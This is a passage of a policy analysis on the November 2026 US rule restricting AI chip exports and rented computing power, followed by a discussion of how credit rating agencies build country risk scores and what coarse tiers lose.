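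In 2025, a cloud company from any top-tier country could apply for the same kind of authorisation as an American one. In the five added countries, the November rule instead exempts only buyers whose ultimate parent is in the United States, so an American data centre in Johor can buy chips without waiting for a licence, but a Japanese competitor there can't. That might make sense if US officials find American companies easier to supervise and punish. It also gives those companies a commercial advantage, and Japan's record on export control doesn't obviously justify the difference in treatment.

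### The control on rented computing power

The rule's other main part closes the rental gap and applies in every country, including Germany and Japan. An exporter needs a licence to supply chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Officials will review applications case by case.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, less than half of what the 2025 rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. That is far too few chips for frontier training. Running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the 2025 rule began to control model weights. The low threshold makes more sense as a guard against running existing models at scale, or against splitting a large project into many small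 rentals.

Splitting is still possible to some degree. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres count together if their operators link them to share resources and balance workloads. A Chinese company might therefore stay under the threshold by renting a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. Its computing power would be scattered instead of in one cluster, which would seriously hinder training a large model but only slightly hinder answering customers' questions.

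The control also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre buys H100s for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company above the threshold, the operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that already serve such customers and want to continue must get a licence by 17 February 2027, or they may "face future export restrictions". They must also look into their customers' direct and indirect owners.

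One exemption covers computing power for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because officials judged these systems a smaller threat to national security. A data centre that rents to a Chinese retailer will have to know what the retailer is running, since a cluster that recommends products can often run other models too.

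### Why those five countries

The published reason for adding the five countries is short. The rule's summary describes them as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and its background section calls the risk "unacceptable". These standards differ, since a risk can be higher than normal and still acceptable. An outsider can't tell from either phrase how much smuggling would put a sixth country on the list.

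The gap in the customs figures and the Megaspeed affair explain part of the reasoning for Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. Brazil is harder to explain this way, because it is on a different continent from the Megaspeed affair and the summary describes it in the same words as the others.

The timing suggests that the scandal mattered as much as any measurement. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, which had just forced out the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Stan (2026), in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, cites a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put off adding Singapore several times and agreed to it only after his department was criticized. If that is right, Singapore's treatment lagged behind officials' concerns for some time and then changed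 because of events in Washington.

The rule's authorship was also unusual. The Bureau normally writes export rules and has the licensing records and enforcement agents, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen this before. Officials relied on a 2018 export control law to skip prior notice and comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies and governments can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

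The Commerce Secretary may add more countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Governments can at least see what kind of conduct could get them downgraded, though "tolerate" is open to interpretation. A country with a small customs service might miss thousands of smuggled chips without tolerating the smuggling.

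Listing a country may have a side effect on its chip designers. US rules presume that certain newly made advanced chips are controlled AI chips for data centres unless the parties can show otherwise. The November rule gives designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to rebut that presumption. A Singaporean firm designing an advanced chip for another purpose could therefore find it harder to get the chip made, even if the firm has never bought an AI chip.

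### How the governments replied

Southeast Asian governments responded more mildly than Europe in 2025. The morning after the rule's release, AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported a joint statement by Singapore's digital and trade ministries that they were studying the details. The government told US officials that it wanted to review the measure with them, and Ang quotes it as insisting that it does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment in data centres. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country had been prepared for it.

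Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, went further in a speech in San Francisco. She said she had spoken to the US deputy secretary of state about "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, and noted that about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reported that the government wanted this access for legitimate businesses. In effect, Singapore was asking Washington to assess buyers individually. The exemption for American-owned buyers already does that to a limited extent, but a careful Singaporean bank does not benefit from it.

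The week before, Singapore's home affairs ministry had complained that it received only limited American help with its investigation of Megaspeed. Teo declined to discuss the complaint, but it bears on how fair the listing was. If a country asks the grading government for evidence about a suspected smuggler and gets little, its slow progress on the case is weak evidence that it tolerates smuggling.

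On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Singapore and the US agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued trusted access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). In early December Singaporean buyers still needed a licence. Some in the industry seemed to expect changes. Ang quotes Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data centre company Digital Realty, as saying, "It's still an interim rule."

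## How a country risk score is built

The November 2026 rule describes the risk of diversion in five countries as above normal but does not score it. Rating agencies and export insurers grade well over a hundred countries and publish much of their method. They all turn evidence into points, combine the points and leave some room for human judgement, but differ in how they combine the points and how far people may change the result.

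### A weighted sum

The simplest method is that of the International Country Risk Guide (ICRG), a monthly rating that the PRS Group, a risk-analysis firm, sells to banks, exporters and investors. It covers 141 countries, according to PRS Group's *Free Sample Information Request* page. PRS Group's *ICRG Methodology* lists 22 components of risk, each with a maximum number of points. Twelve political components add up to 100 points, five financial ones to 50 and five economic ones to 50. More points mean less risk. PRS Group's *Guide to Data Variables* gives the formula for the overall score:

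Composite = 0.5 × (political + financial + economic)

A country with 70 political, 40 financial and 35 economic points scores 72.5, half their sum. The firm calls 80 or more "very low risk" and anything below 50 "very high risk".

The financial and economic points come from fixed scales. For example, a country gets five points if its income per head is at least two and a half times the average of the countries covered, and none if it is less than a tenth of the average. The political points, which make up half of the composite score, depend on the judgement of editors, who answer a set list of questions about each country.

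Each component's maximum points act as its weight. The components most relevant to smuggling are probably corruption (6 points), law and order (6) and the quality of the bureaucracy (4), which together make up 8 per cent of the composite. A country could get zero for corruption and still score 97 out of 100. PRS Group accepts that a good rating on one component can make up for a poor one elsewhere. That is reasonable for a lender, because a government with large reserves can repay its debts even if its customs officers take bribes, but those reserves don't stop the officers from letting smuggled chips through.

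The firm also invites customers to change the weights to suit their business, so two exporters can get different scores for the same country from the same data.

### Averages, a matrix and the weakest link

S&P scores a government from 1 (strongest) to 6 (weakest) on each of its institutions, economy, external position, public finances and monetary policy. Analysts average the institutional and economic scores into one profile and the other three into a second, then look up the pair in a matrix (S&P Global Ratings, *How We Rate Sovereigns*, 2019). A country with 2.0 on the first profile and 4.8 on the second gets BBB−, so its strong institutions make up for only some of its financial weakness.

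The final rating is normally within one notch (one step on the rating scale) of the matrix result. Analysts may move it further from that result for listed reasons, such as extremely weak external liquidity. The method dates from December 2017, and S&P Global Ratings' *Sovereign Ratings Score Snapshot* (2025) still used it.

*Sovereigns* (2022) sets out the stages in which Moody's builds its score. Analysts first score economic strength, weighting income per head at 35 per cent, the size of the economy at 30 per cent, growth at 25 per cent and how much growth fluctuates at 10 per cent. They average this with a score for institutions and governance, then add fiscal strength, whose weight varies between countries. Finally, they adjust for the risk of a sudden shock. The result is a three-notch range, and the rating committee usually chooses a rating within it but doesn't have to. Analysts have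 more freedom earlier, when they can move the economic score by up to nine notches.

For the shock adjustment, Moody's considers politics, the government's access to cash, the banks and the country's external finances, and counts only the worst of the four instead of adding them up. Its reason, according to Di Gioia and Imperato's *Sovereign Ratings* (2023), is that a crisis in one area tends to set off the others.

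A weakest-link rule also has some appeal for AI access, though for a different reason. Someone who wants to steal model weights needs only one way in, such as an unvetted technician, even if the building has excellent locks. The drawback is that a single mistaken input can decide the whole grade.

### A regression with limited adjustment

Fitch uses a statistical model with 18 variables. It multiplies each variable by a coefficient that is the same for every country, adds up the results and adds a constant. One point in the total equals one notch. Fitch Ratings' *Finland* (2022) shows the whole calculation:

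| Part of the model | Finland's points, October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Structure (governance, income, size, default history, money supply) | 10.90 |
| Growth and inflation | −0.82 |
| Public finances | −1.82 |
| External finances | 2.27 |
| Constant | 4.49 |
| Total | 15.02, equivalent to AA+ |

Governance has the largest weight, at 20.3 per cent, followed by income per head at 13.3 per cent. The governance figure is a country's percentile on the Worldwide Governance Indicators, six annual World Bank measures covering matters such as corruption and the rule of law. Finland's percentile was 96.5, which added about seven notches to its score at a coefficient of 0.074. If it had been 50 with everything else unchanged, the model would have rated Finland A+, three notches lower. Public debt counts for less. Finland's total score was about half a point above the bottom of the AA+ band, and its debt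 would have had to rise by roughly 24 percentage points of GDP to lower its rating by one notch.

Governance enters the score as a percentile, so a country's score can fall when other countries' institutions improve and its own stay the same. A relative measure might suit an official who has to ration a fixed supply of chips. It is less suitable for deciding whether a country is safe enough, because the risk of chips being smuggled through its ports doesn't depend on how many other countries' ports are worse.

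A committee may then adjust the calculated result by up to three notches in either direction, and Fitch publishes the size of the adjustment and the reason for it. Fitch re-estimates the coefficients at least once a year, so the 2022 weights are only a guide to today's. UNU's *Fitch's Recent Revision Signals a Notable Shift in Sovereign Debt Governance* reports that Fitch revised its criteria in April 2026 but called the change immaterial. The model still had 18 variables in July 2026.

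### A model, then a meeting

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes country risk grades from 0 (safest) to 7. A country's grade determines the minimum premium that a state-backed export insurer may charge to cover a sale there. Without a common minimum, governments could subsidise their exporters by underpricing the insurance.

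A statistical model first scores each country using economic data and the insurers' record of being paid, and country experts then adjust the result for politics and other matters that the data miss, according to *Country Classification* by the Czech export insurer EGAP. The experts work for the insurers. They review every country at least once a year and publish the grades but keep their discussions strictly confidential, according to the OECD's *Country risk classification* page.

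*OECD updates country risk assessment model*, from the Swedish export insurer EKN, describes a revision that took effect in January 2024. The experts had been departing more and more from the model's results, so the insurers rebuilt it to give more weight to governance and institutions. The experts still set the final grade. Only that grade is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had missed real changes or the experts' judgment had drifted. Fitch's practice of publishing both the model's result and the final grade is better in this respect.

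The insurers have a financial reason to grade countries carefully, because they base premiums on these grades and pay claims when buyers default. Export control officials bear no comparable loss when they misjudge a country.

### How far judgement moves a grade

Fitch's published adjustments show that judgement can matter most near a cut-off. In July 2026 its model put Serbia at BBB−, the lowest investment grade. The committee took off one notch, citing political uncertainty and geopolitical risk, which left Serbia below investment grade (*Fitch Affirms Serbia at 'BB+'; Outlook Positive*, 2026). In August, Fitch rated Kuwait AA−, two notches below the model's AA+, partly because the country's spending on subsidies and wages would be hard to cut (Fitch Ratings, 2026). This adjustment was larger but probably mattered less, because Kuwait remained well inside investment grade.

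Di Gioia and Imperato rebuilt the models that S&P, Moody's, Fitch and the smaller agency DBRS use, applied them to Italy with data for 2020, and compared the results with the agencies' reports. Fitch's model implied A−, but its committee took off the full three notches and rated Italy BBB−, one notch above junk. DBRS analysts took off two. Di Gioia and Imperato found that the committees had concentrated on Italy's weaknesses, which outweighed strengths such as 25 years of budget surpluses before interest payments. Italy hasn't defaulted since, but this doesn't settle whether the committees were too harsh, because most countries rated BBB− don't default within a few years.

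A committee's judgement may add information, such as the Serbian president's suggestion of an early election, which a three-year average of economic data would not have included. But judgement also allows preferences to affect the rating. In *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (2017), Fuchs and Gehring tested whether nine agencies based in six countries rated their home countries, and countries with close ties to them, higher than economic and political circumstances justified. Those circumstances explained most of the differences in ratings, but there was also a home bias, which grew after the 2008 financial crisis. The bias seemed to follow economic and cultural ties rather than geopolitical ones.

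Fuchs and Gehring could detect the bias because agencies from several countries had rated the same governments. That comparison isn't possible for US chip controls, because one government does all the grading. Bias would also be hard to define there, because the 2025 rule openly took shared interests into account.

### The dispute over African ratings

African governments have long complained that the big agencies rate them too harshly. In 2023 the United Nations Development Programme estimated that less subjective ratings could save African countries up to $74.5 billion, counting both excess interest and lending they had missed out on. The estimate compared the agencies' ratings with those from a more mechanical scoring model, so it depends on that model's accuracy. If a country really is riskier than the model implies, any savings from a better rating would not have lasted. The agencies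 deny bias and say they apply the same published criteria everywhere. In 2025 the African Union was preparing to launch a competitor, the African Credit Rating Agency.

*Country risk ratings in an age of geopolitical upheaval and climate change* (Toft and della Faille, 2025), written by two risk managers at export insurers, offers some support for the agencies. It cites International Monetary Fund research that found weaker institutions largely explain why sub-Saharan governments get lower ratings than comparable governments elsewhere.

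That would settle the matter if the measures of institutions were sound, but critics dispute them too. NatureFinance's *Getting institutional assessments right* (2026) argues that many governance assessments rely on surveys of perceptions, are slow to register reforms and use indicators that were not designed to predict default. If foreign experts underrate African institutions, a study that controls for their opinions will miss the bias because it is already in the data. Agreement between agencies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw heavily on the same source, the World Bank's indicators, as Kelly, Dominello and Paik (2025) point out in *A Global Trust Index for Sovereign & Sub-Sovereign Assessments*.

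Applying the same criteria to every country doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A government that built an AI access score from the same governance data would face this dispute too.

### What an AI access score could use

Credit grades would give absurd results if they were used to decide access to frontier AI, although borrowing them would be the easiest option. The OECD's *Country Risk Classifications of the Participants to the Arrangement* (2024) put China at 2 and Brazil at 4, which makes China the safer country for an export insurer. Fitch Ratings graded both Macau and Taiwan AA in October 2022, but the 2025 chip rule put Taiwan in its top tier and Macau in its bottom one. An older version of the OECD's *Country risk classification* page says the grades are only for setting premiums and that nobody involved endorses any other use.

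An AI score would need other inputs, and each of the obvious candidates has problems.

**Strategic trade controls.** The Peddling Peril Index, from the Institute for Science and International Security, ranks about 200 countries and territories on how well they control trade in goods useful for weapons. It covers international commitments, laws, enforcement, and the ability to monitor trade and stop illicit financing. It is the closest existing measure of diversion risk. New editions have come out about every two years, but smuggling routes can move within months. Rich countries fill most of the top places, partly because licensing offices and trained customs officers cost money. That part of the link with income belongs in a risk score, since a country without inspectors is easier to smuggle through. But the index grew out of concern about nuclear proliferation, and a customs service trained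 to spot centrifuge parts may miss servers.

**Cybersecurity.** The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, published five editions of its Global Cybersecurity Index between 2015 and 2024. The index relies largely on a questionnaire that governments fill in about their laws, technical bodies, strategies, training and cooperation. Scores track income only loosely, because a poor country can pass a law or set up an agency cheaply. Rwanda and Tanzania were in the top tier in 2024, together with the United States, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. The Estonian e-Governance Academy's National Cyber Security Index is updated more often, as governments supply new evidence. It shows each country's score next to its level of digital development, so readers can see which countries do better than their development would suggest. Neither index measures how well a particular data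 centre guards model weights, which a developer would need to know before sending them there.

Enforcement records, such as prosecutions, fines, seizures and blacklisted companies, are direct evidence about smuggling, and new cases appear all the time. They probably depend more on how much a country trades and how closely American investigators watch it than on its income. A high count can mean that a lot of smuggling happens in a country or that its authorities are good at catching it. An official would have to separate the cases that local authorities brought from those that foreigners uncovered, and count only the first kind in the country's favour.

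**Corruption and the rule of law.** The World Bank's governance indicators and Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index both come out annually and cover most of the world. They mainly measure how experts, business people and others perceive governance and corruption. Both are closely linked to income. In Fitch Ratings' figures for 2022, the typical AAA country had an income of about $70,700 per head and was at the 94th percentile for governance, compared with $28,600 and the 76th percentile for the typical A-rated country. This exaggerates the link somewhat, since Fitch uses both measures to decide who gets AAA. Still, a score that gave governance a lot of weight would tend to give rich countries access and poor countries restrictions, whatever their record on chips. It could also wrongly rate a well-governed trading hub as low-risk.

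### Testing a score when the outcomes are hidden

The OECD's insurers can run their model on old data and check whether it would have flagged the countries that later defaulted, because there have been enough public defaults over the decades. Even in finance, this test is weak for the safest grades, where defaults almost never happen. But people would have noticed if countries graded 2 had defaulted more often than countries graded 5.

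Nobody can run that test on hidden diversion, or on the theft of model weights, which the owner may not notice because copying a file leaves the original in place. The known cases are also a misleading sample, because they depend on how much smuggling each country detects. Suppose that smugglers move 1,000 chips through each of two countries, and customs catches 40 per cent of them in the first and 10 per cent in the second. The records would show 400 diverted chips in the first country and 100 in the second. In a model fitted to those records, better customs enforcement would raise a country's risk score, and the country with weaker enforcement would be allowed more chips.

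One way around this is to choose which data centres to inspect at random, so that detection doesn't depend on suspicion or on the host country's effort. This would be slow to produce answers if diversion is rare. If 2 per cent of sites in a country had diverted chips, inspectors who visited 50 of them would have about a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing. If the rate were 4 per cent, the chance would still be about 13 per cent. A clean result from 50 visits is only modest evidence that a country is safe, and few countries have many more than 50 sites with large numbers of advanced chips. Random inspections would be better at identifying countries where diversion is common than at ranking those where it is rare.

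Another possibility is to fit a model to past decisions. Fitch does something like this, estimating its coefficients from ratings it has already given. A government could do the same with its old licensing decisions and get a consistent, well-documented score. But the score would only predict what officials would have decided. If they had trusted allies too readily, the score would understate the risk of allies. Fitch can at least check its ratings against later defaults.

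### When the weights decide

With no outcomes to test the weights against, someone has to choose them. Suppose a government scores countries from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, on three inputs: enforcement of trade controls, rule of law and cybersecurity. Enforcement counts for 30 per cent and the other two for 35 per cent each. Any country that scores 70 or more gets chips without a licence.

Arda has excellent courts and secure data centres but a small customs service. Belan is weaker on both but checks its exports carefully.

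| | Enforcement | Rule of law | Cybersecurity | Score with enforcement at 30% | Score with enforcement at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arda | 40 | 90 | 80 | 71.5 | 62.5 |
| Belan | 80 | 60 | 70 | 69.5 | 72.5 |

At first Arda gets chips freely and Belan needs licences. Then, in response to a smuggling scandal, officials raise the weight on enforcement to 50 per cent, with 25 per cent for each of the others. The two countries swap places, although neither has changed.

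Both weightings are defensible. Enforcement probably deserves more weight if the government is deciding about chips, and cybersecurity if it is deciding about model weights. A weakest-link rule, which ranks countries by their lowest score, would put Belan (60) above Arda (40). In the weighted sum, their order flips when the weight on enforcement crosses a third. An official choosing between 30 and 35 per cent would therefore decide which country ranks higher, perhaps without knowing it, and no record of past diversion is good enough to show which figure is right.

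## How many tiers, and what is lost between them

Once officials have scored Arda and Belan, they have to decide how many tiers to divide the scale into. With cut-offs at 50 and 75, both countries would be in the middle tier under either weighting, so the choice of weights wouldn't affect their access. But a country that scored 51 would get the same access as one that scored 74. More tiers would separate those two, but would also add cut-offs that a country could narrowly miss.

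### The variation inside a tier

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much scores differ. When officials replace scores with tiers, they keep the differences between tiers and discard those within them. The share of the variance within tiers therefore measures how much they discard.

Suppose that countries' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The variance of an even spread is its width squared, divided by 12, which gives about 833 for the whole scale. A tier covering a share w of the scale is w times as wide, so the variance inside it is w² times the total. The tier also holds a share w of the countries, so it accounts for w × w², or w³, of the total variance. Adding up the tiers gives:

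Share hidden = w₁³ + w₂³ + … + wₙ³

With n equal tiers, the share of variation hidden is 1/n². Two tiers hide 25 per cent, three hide 11 per cent and seven hide 2 per cent, so the first few cut-offs capture most of the variation. For a given number of tiers, unequal ones always hide more. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) gives the same answer for two tiers. In its worked example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and graded pass or fail at the midpoint, which leaves an average squared error of 1/48, a quarter of the total variance of 1/12.

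The three tiers of the 2025 US rule were very unequal in size. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, or about 25 in all. The table uses an assumed total of about 195 countries and territories outside the United States.

| Tier | Countries | Share of countries | Share of all variation hidden in the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 | 9% | 0.1% |
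| Middle | about 152 | 78% | 47% |
| Bottom | about 25 | 13% | 0.2% |

The total hidden share is 48 per cent, more than four times what three equal tiers would hide and nearly twice what two equal tiers would. Someone who knew nothing about a country and guessed a score of 50 would typically be off by about 29 points. Learning that the country was in the middle tier would have reduced that error only to about 22.5 points. One more cut-off through the middle of that tier would have lowered the hidden share to 12 per cent.

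If the countries that need licences under the November 2026 rule make up about a quarter of the total, the rule's basic two-group division hides about 44 per cent, slightly less than the three tiers did.

### If risk is not spread evenly

These figures depend on scores being evenly spread, and nobody has published the scores that would test this. If top-tier countries all scored within 5 points of 90, middle-tier countries within 5 of 50 and bottom-tier countries within 5 of 10, the tiers would match three natural groups and hide only about 2 per cent of the variation. If the middle tier instead contained two groups of equal size, one near 80 and the other near 20, the hidden share would rise to about two thirds. The second case looks closer to the truth, since Switzerland and Yemen were both in the middle tier.

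The formula also assumes that the tiers are in order of risk. If Poland was safer than some of the eighteen favoured partners, the tiers hid more than the calculation suggests. On the other hand, the formula gives Tuvalu the same weight as India. Weighting countries by the size of their economies would make the tiers much closer to equal, because China was in the bottom one and Germany, Japan and Britain were in the top one. The hidden share would then be smaller. This weighting is probably fairer for someone who cares about the total flow of chips, but the smaller share is less reassuring for a small country that the rule grouped with riskier ones.

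### What a noisy score does

In the example so far, officials know each country's true score. Suppose instead that the score can be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The 10-point figure is an assumption, because nobody can measure the real margin of error while most diversion stays hidden.

A country whose true score is at a cut-off has a 50 per cent chance of being placed on the wrong side. That chance falls steadily to zero for a country 10 points away, so it averages 25 per cent within 10 points of the cut-off. Since 20 per cent of countries are in that range, each cut-off misplaces about 5 per cent of all countries.

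| Equal tiers | Variation hidden if scores are exact | Countries in the wrong tier, with a 10-point margin of error | Variation left unexplained, with the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 5% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 11% | 10% | 13.8% |
| 7 | 2% | 30% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 1% | 45% | 4.5% |

About 20 of 195 countries would be in the wrong tier with three tiers, and nearly 60 with seven. But the unexplained share in the last column keeps falling as tiers are added, because even a noisy score contains some information and finer tiers preserve more of it. Publishing the noisy scores themselves would still leave about 4 per cent unexplained, so using more than seven tiers would gain little.

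Noise is therefore a weaker argument for coarse tiers than it first appears. Every misplaced country in the seven-tier system is only one tier off, and the tiers are narrow. But if every misplacement causes a diplomatic quarrel or upsets a data centre contract, however small the error, 60 misplacements are worse than 20. The choice of how many tiers to use depends partly on how abruptly access changes at each cut-off.

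A larger margin of error makes fine tiers harder to justify. If scores could be wrong by 20 points, even a three-tier system would misplace a fifth of all countries, and a seven-tier system would put some countries two tiers away from the right one. Credit ratings may already be finer than the evidence supports. Fitch allows its committees to move a country by three notches, which suggests that its model can't distinguish reliably between neighbouring notches.

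### When Moody's added grades

In 1982 Moody's split each of the five letter grades from Aa to B into three, which let researchers study the effect of finer tiers. A company rated A became A1, A2 or A3, and the scale went from nine grades to nineteen. *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes* (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999) says this was the first refinement in the 73 years that Moody's had been rating bonds. If the new grades cut each old one into equal thirds, they captured eight ninths of the variation within it.

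It's usually hard to tell whether a bond's price moved because of a new rating or because of the bad news behind it. To avoid this problem, Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, studied the 1982 change, when Moody's refined all its ratings at once, without warning, though the companies' risks had not changed. They looked at how prices moved when a company's new grade was better or worse than expected.

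Bonds gained value when the new grade was better than expected and lost value when it was worse. Shares moved the opposite way, and the total value of the company didn't change. This makes sense if investors had learned about risk rather than profits. Shareholders keep the gains when a risky company does well, while bondholders share the losses when it fails, so news that a company is safer shifts value from shareholders to bondholders. Kliger and Sarig also found from option prices that traders expected smaller swings in the share price after a good surprise, which fits this explanation.

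Tang (2009), in *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access*, studied how the change affected companies. Investors had already partly guessed which companies were stronger, because earlier bond yields partly predicted the new grades. Even so, borrowing costs fell further for companies at the top of their old grade than for those at the bottom. The stronger companies went on to issue more debt, invest more, hold less cash and grow faster, so the old coarse grades had evidently been holding some of them back.

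Liu and colleagues also found a statistically significant change in yields on the bonds that got the worse new grades.

Coarse tiers probably do more harm in law than in credit ratings, because investors can partly correct for a coarse rating, while exporters have to follow the rule. Before 1982, an investor who thought one A-rated company was safer than another could accept a lower interest rate from it. Under the 2025 chip rule, an exporter who was sure that Switzerland was safe still couldn't have sold it more than its allocation without some other authorisation.

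The 1982 results are harder to interpret because regulators and investment funds already had rules based on ratings, as *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) explains. A company that went from Baa to Baa3 was now one notch above junk, and investors might have sold its bonds for that reason even if they had learned nothing about its finances. The 1982 studies can't separate this effect from the effect of new information.

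Bernstein and colleagues therefore studied 1909, when John Moody published the first letter grades for railroad bonds and no rules depended on them. A grade worse than the market had expected raised a bond's yield by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points, or about 3 to 5 per cent of the average yield. The grades could largely be reproduced from public accounts, so the researchers suggest that investors benefited from having the information in a simple form. Within months, newspapers were comparing the yields of bonds with the same grade and recommending trades based on the differences. Readers had begun to treat all bonds with the same grade as equally risky, which was convenient but introduced the error that the formula measures.

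A later change at Moody's shows that a new label can matter even without finer grades. In 2010 it raised the ratings of many American municipal bonds by up to three notches, to match the scale it used for companies and countries. *The Economic Effects of Public Financing* (Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira, 2015) compared local governments whose ratings rose with those whose ratings didn't. Over the next three years, borrowing by the upgraded group grew by about 22 per cent more, and the yields on their new bonds fell by about 0.4 percentage points more. Moody's had said that the change did not reflect any improvement in the borrowers. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* notes that Moody's had also published its method beforehand, and attributes the reaction to investors' fixation on grades. A country's label would matter even to a well-informed seller of AI chips, because the access rule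 depends on it.

### Coarse grades and effort

Despite these drawbacks of wide tiers, economists have found conditions in which coarse grades motivate more effort than exact ones. *Grading Exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2009) models students who care mainly about their rank in class and can raise their scores through effort. Suppose a strong student scores 75 without studying and 90 with it, while a weak student scores 45 without studying and 60 with it. If the teacher posts exact scores, the strong student comes first either way and has no reason to study. If everyone between 40 and 85 gets a B, the strong student has to study to be ranked above the weak one. When abilities differ widely, the best fixed scale in this model is always coarse, and it gives fewer A's than there are top students.

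The small top tier of 2025 looks a bit like this, and governments care about rank, as European complaints about second-class status showed. But they also want the chips, which have no counterpart in the exam model. More importantly, a student knows what an A requires, while Poland had no published score and so could not tell how much stricter its enforcement had to be to reach the top tier, or whether enforcement was the problem.

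Wide tiers also give countries very little reason to improve unless they are near the cut-off, where the incentive is strong. On the evenly spread scale, a country in the centre of the 2025 middle tier would have had to improve by 39 points to leave it. With seven equal tiers, no country below the top tier is more than about 14 points from the next one up.

Dubey and Geanakoplos also prove that fixed standards motivate students better than grading on a curve, provided that one student's score doesn't affect another's. Diversion probably violates that condition. If Malaysia tightens its customs checks, smugglers may move to Thailand and worsen its score, even though Thailand's own checks haven't changed.

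*Can information imprecision be valuable?* (Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, 2024) describes another way a coarse grade can encourage effort. Its model has good companies, bad ones and intermediate ones whose projects pay off only if they work hard. With precise ratings, lenders would have to charge the intermediate companies so much interest that the companies would keep too little of the reward to make the effort, so lenders refuse them. If the rating agency gives them the same grade as the good companies, they can borrow cheaply and the effort becomes worthwhile.

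A government might likewise put a middling country in the top tier, hoping it would build a data centre industry and then police its exports to protect it. This works only if the benefit is large enough to change the country's behaviour. Malaysia attracted heavy data centre investment while it could still buy chips without a licence, but if the gap in the customs figures does reflect smuggling, the industry's value was not enough to prevent it. The losses also fall on different people. In the model, good companies subsidise intermediate ones through slightly higher interest, whereas if a country fails to police its exports, chips leak to users the controls were meant to exclude.

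Huang and Winton (2017) also find coarse ratings preferable, in a model where borrowers are tempted not to repay and lenders can exclude those who don't. The threat of exclusion works on countries as long as the supplier can detect a breach and the country can't buy comparable chips elsewhere. In early 2025 the lack of alternatives was the easier condition to meet, because China was short of advanced chips.

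### Coarse grades that suit the grader

Graders may also choose coarse scales because of their own conflicts of interest. *Information reliability and welfare* (Goel and Thakor, 2015) models a rating agency that wants to please both the companies it rates and the investors who read the ratings, so it is tempted to inflate grades slightly. On a fine scale it could raise every company's grade by one step with little exaggeration, so investors would stop believing the grades. A coarse scale prevents this because raising a grade by even one step would exaggerate more than the agency is willing to. Investors can then believe the ratings, but coarse ratings can still leave everyone worse off than accurate fine ones would.

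The US government wants foreign investment and good relations as well as secure chips. A three-tier list makes favours more conspicuous than a numerical score would, but it doesn't prevent them. Moving Saudi Arabia to the top tier would have drawn more attention than raising its score from 48 to 52, but in 2025 the administration dropped the tiers and made separate deals with the Gulf states.

The model also assumes that outsiders can't check the grader's information. That is true of classified intelligence about smugglers, but much less true of trade statistics or court cases. A government has to convince Congress, exporters and other governments, and it could make a finer scale more believable to them by publishing the evidence behind it.

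Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument concerns voluntary schemes. A mediocre company won't pay for a certificate that shows it is mediocre, but it may pay for one that shows only a pass, because excellent companies get the same certificate. In their example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose applying costs a company as much as 0.4 points of quality are worth. With exact grades, only companies above 0.8 apply, and the rest form one ungraded group. By the sum of cubes, that group hides 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the variation. A pass mark at 0.5 hides only 25 per cent, because every company above it applies.

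This argument doesn't justify coarse country tiers, since Washington can grade Malaysia whether or not Malaysia applies. Harbaugh and Rasmusen expect finer grades where grading is compulsory. Only five of the 174 voluntary environmental labels they examined had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels did. Their reasoning applies better to how the 2025 rule vetted individual companies, because companies had to volunteer and pay for audits. A plain "validated" status may well have attracted more applicants than a published security score.

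### Are fewer tiers easier to enforce?

The practical argument for few tiers is that customs officers, exporters and buyers all have to apply them. If each tier has its own fixed response, as Caputo and colleagues recommend for AI systems, each added tier needs another response. If officials write a separate rule for passing chips from each safer tier to each riskier one, three tiers need three rules and seven need 21. With more tiers, the difficulty that the 2025 rule would have created at the German–Polish border would have arisen at more borders inside the European Union.

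That is a good reason to limit the number of different rules, but a weaker reason to limit the number of grades. The OECD's export insurers can apply eight grades without much trouble, because they only have to look up the minimum premium for each. The 2025 chip allocations could have worked the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that risk varied between destinations, yet set one figure for the whole middle tier. Separate allocations would have made the table longer without requiring a new kind of licence, though officials would have had to defend each figure to the country concerned.

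## Cliff effects at the boundary between tiers

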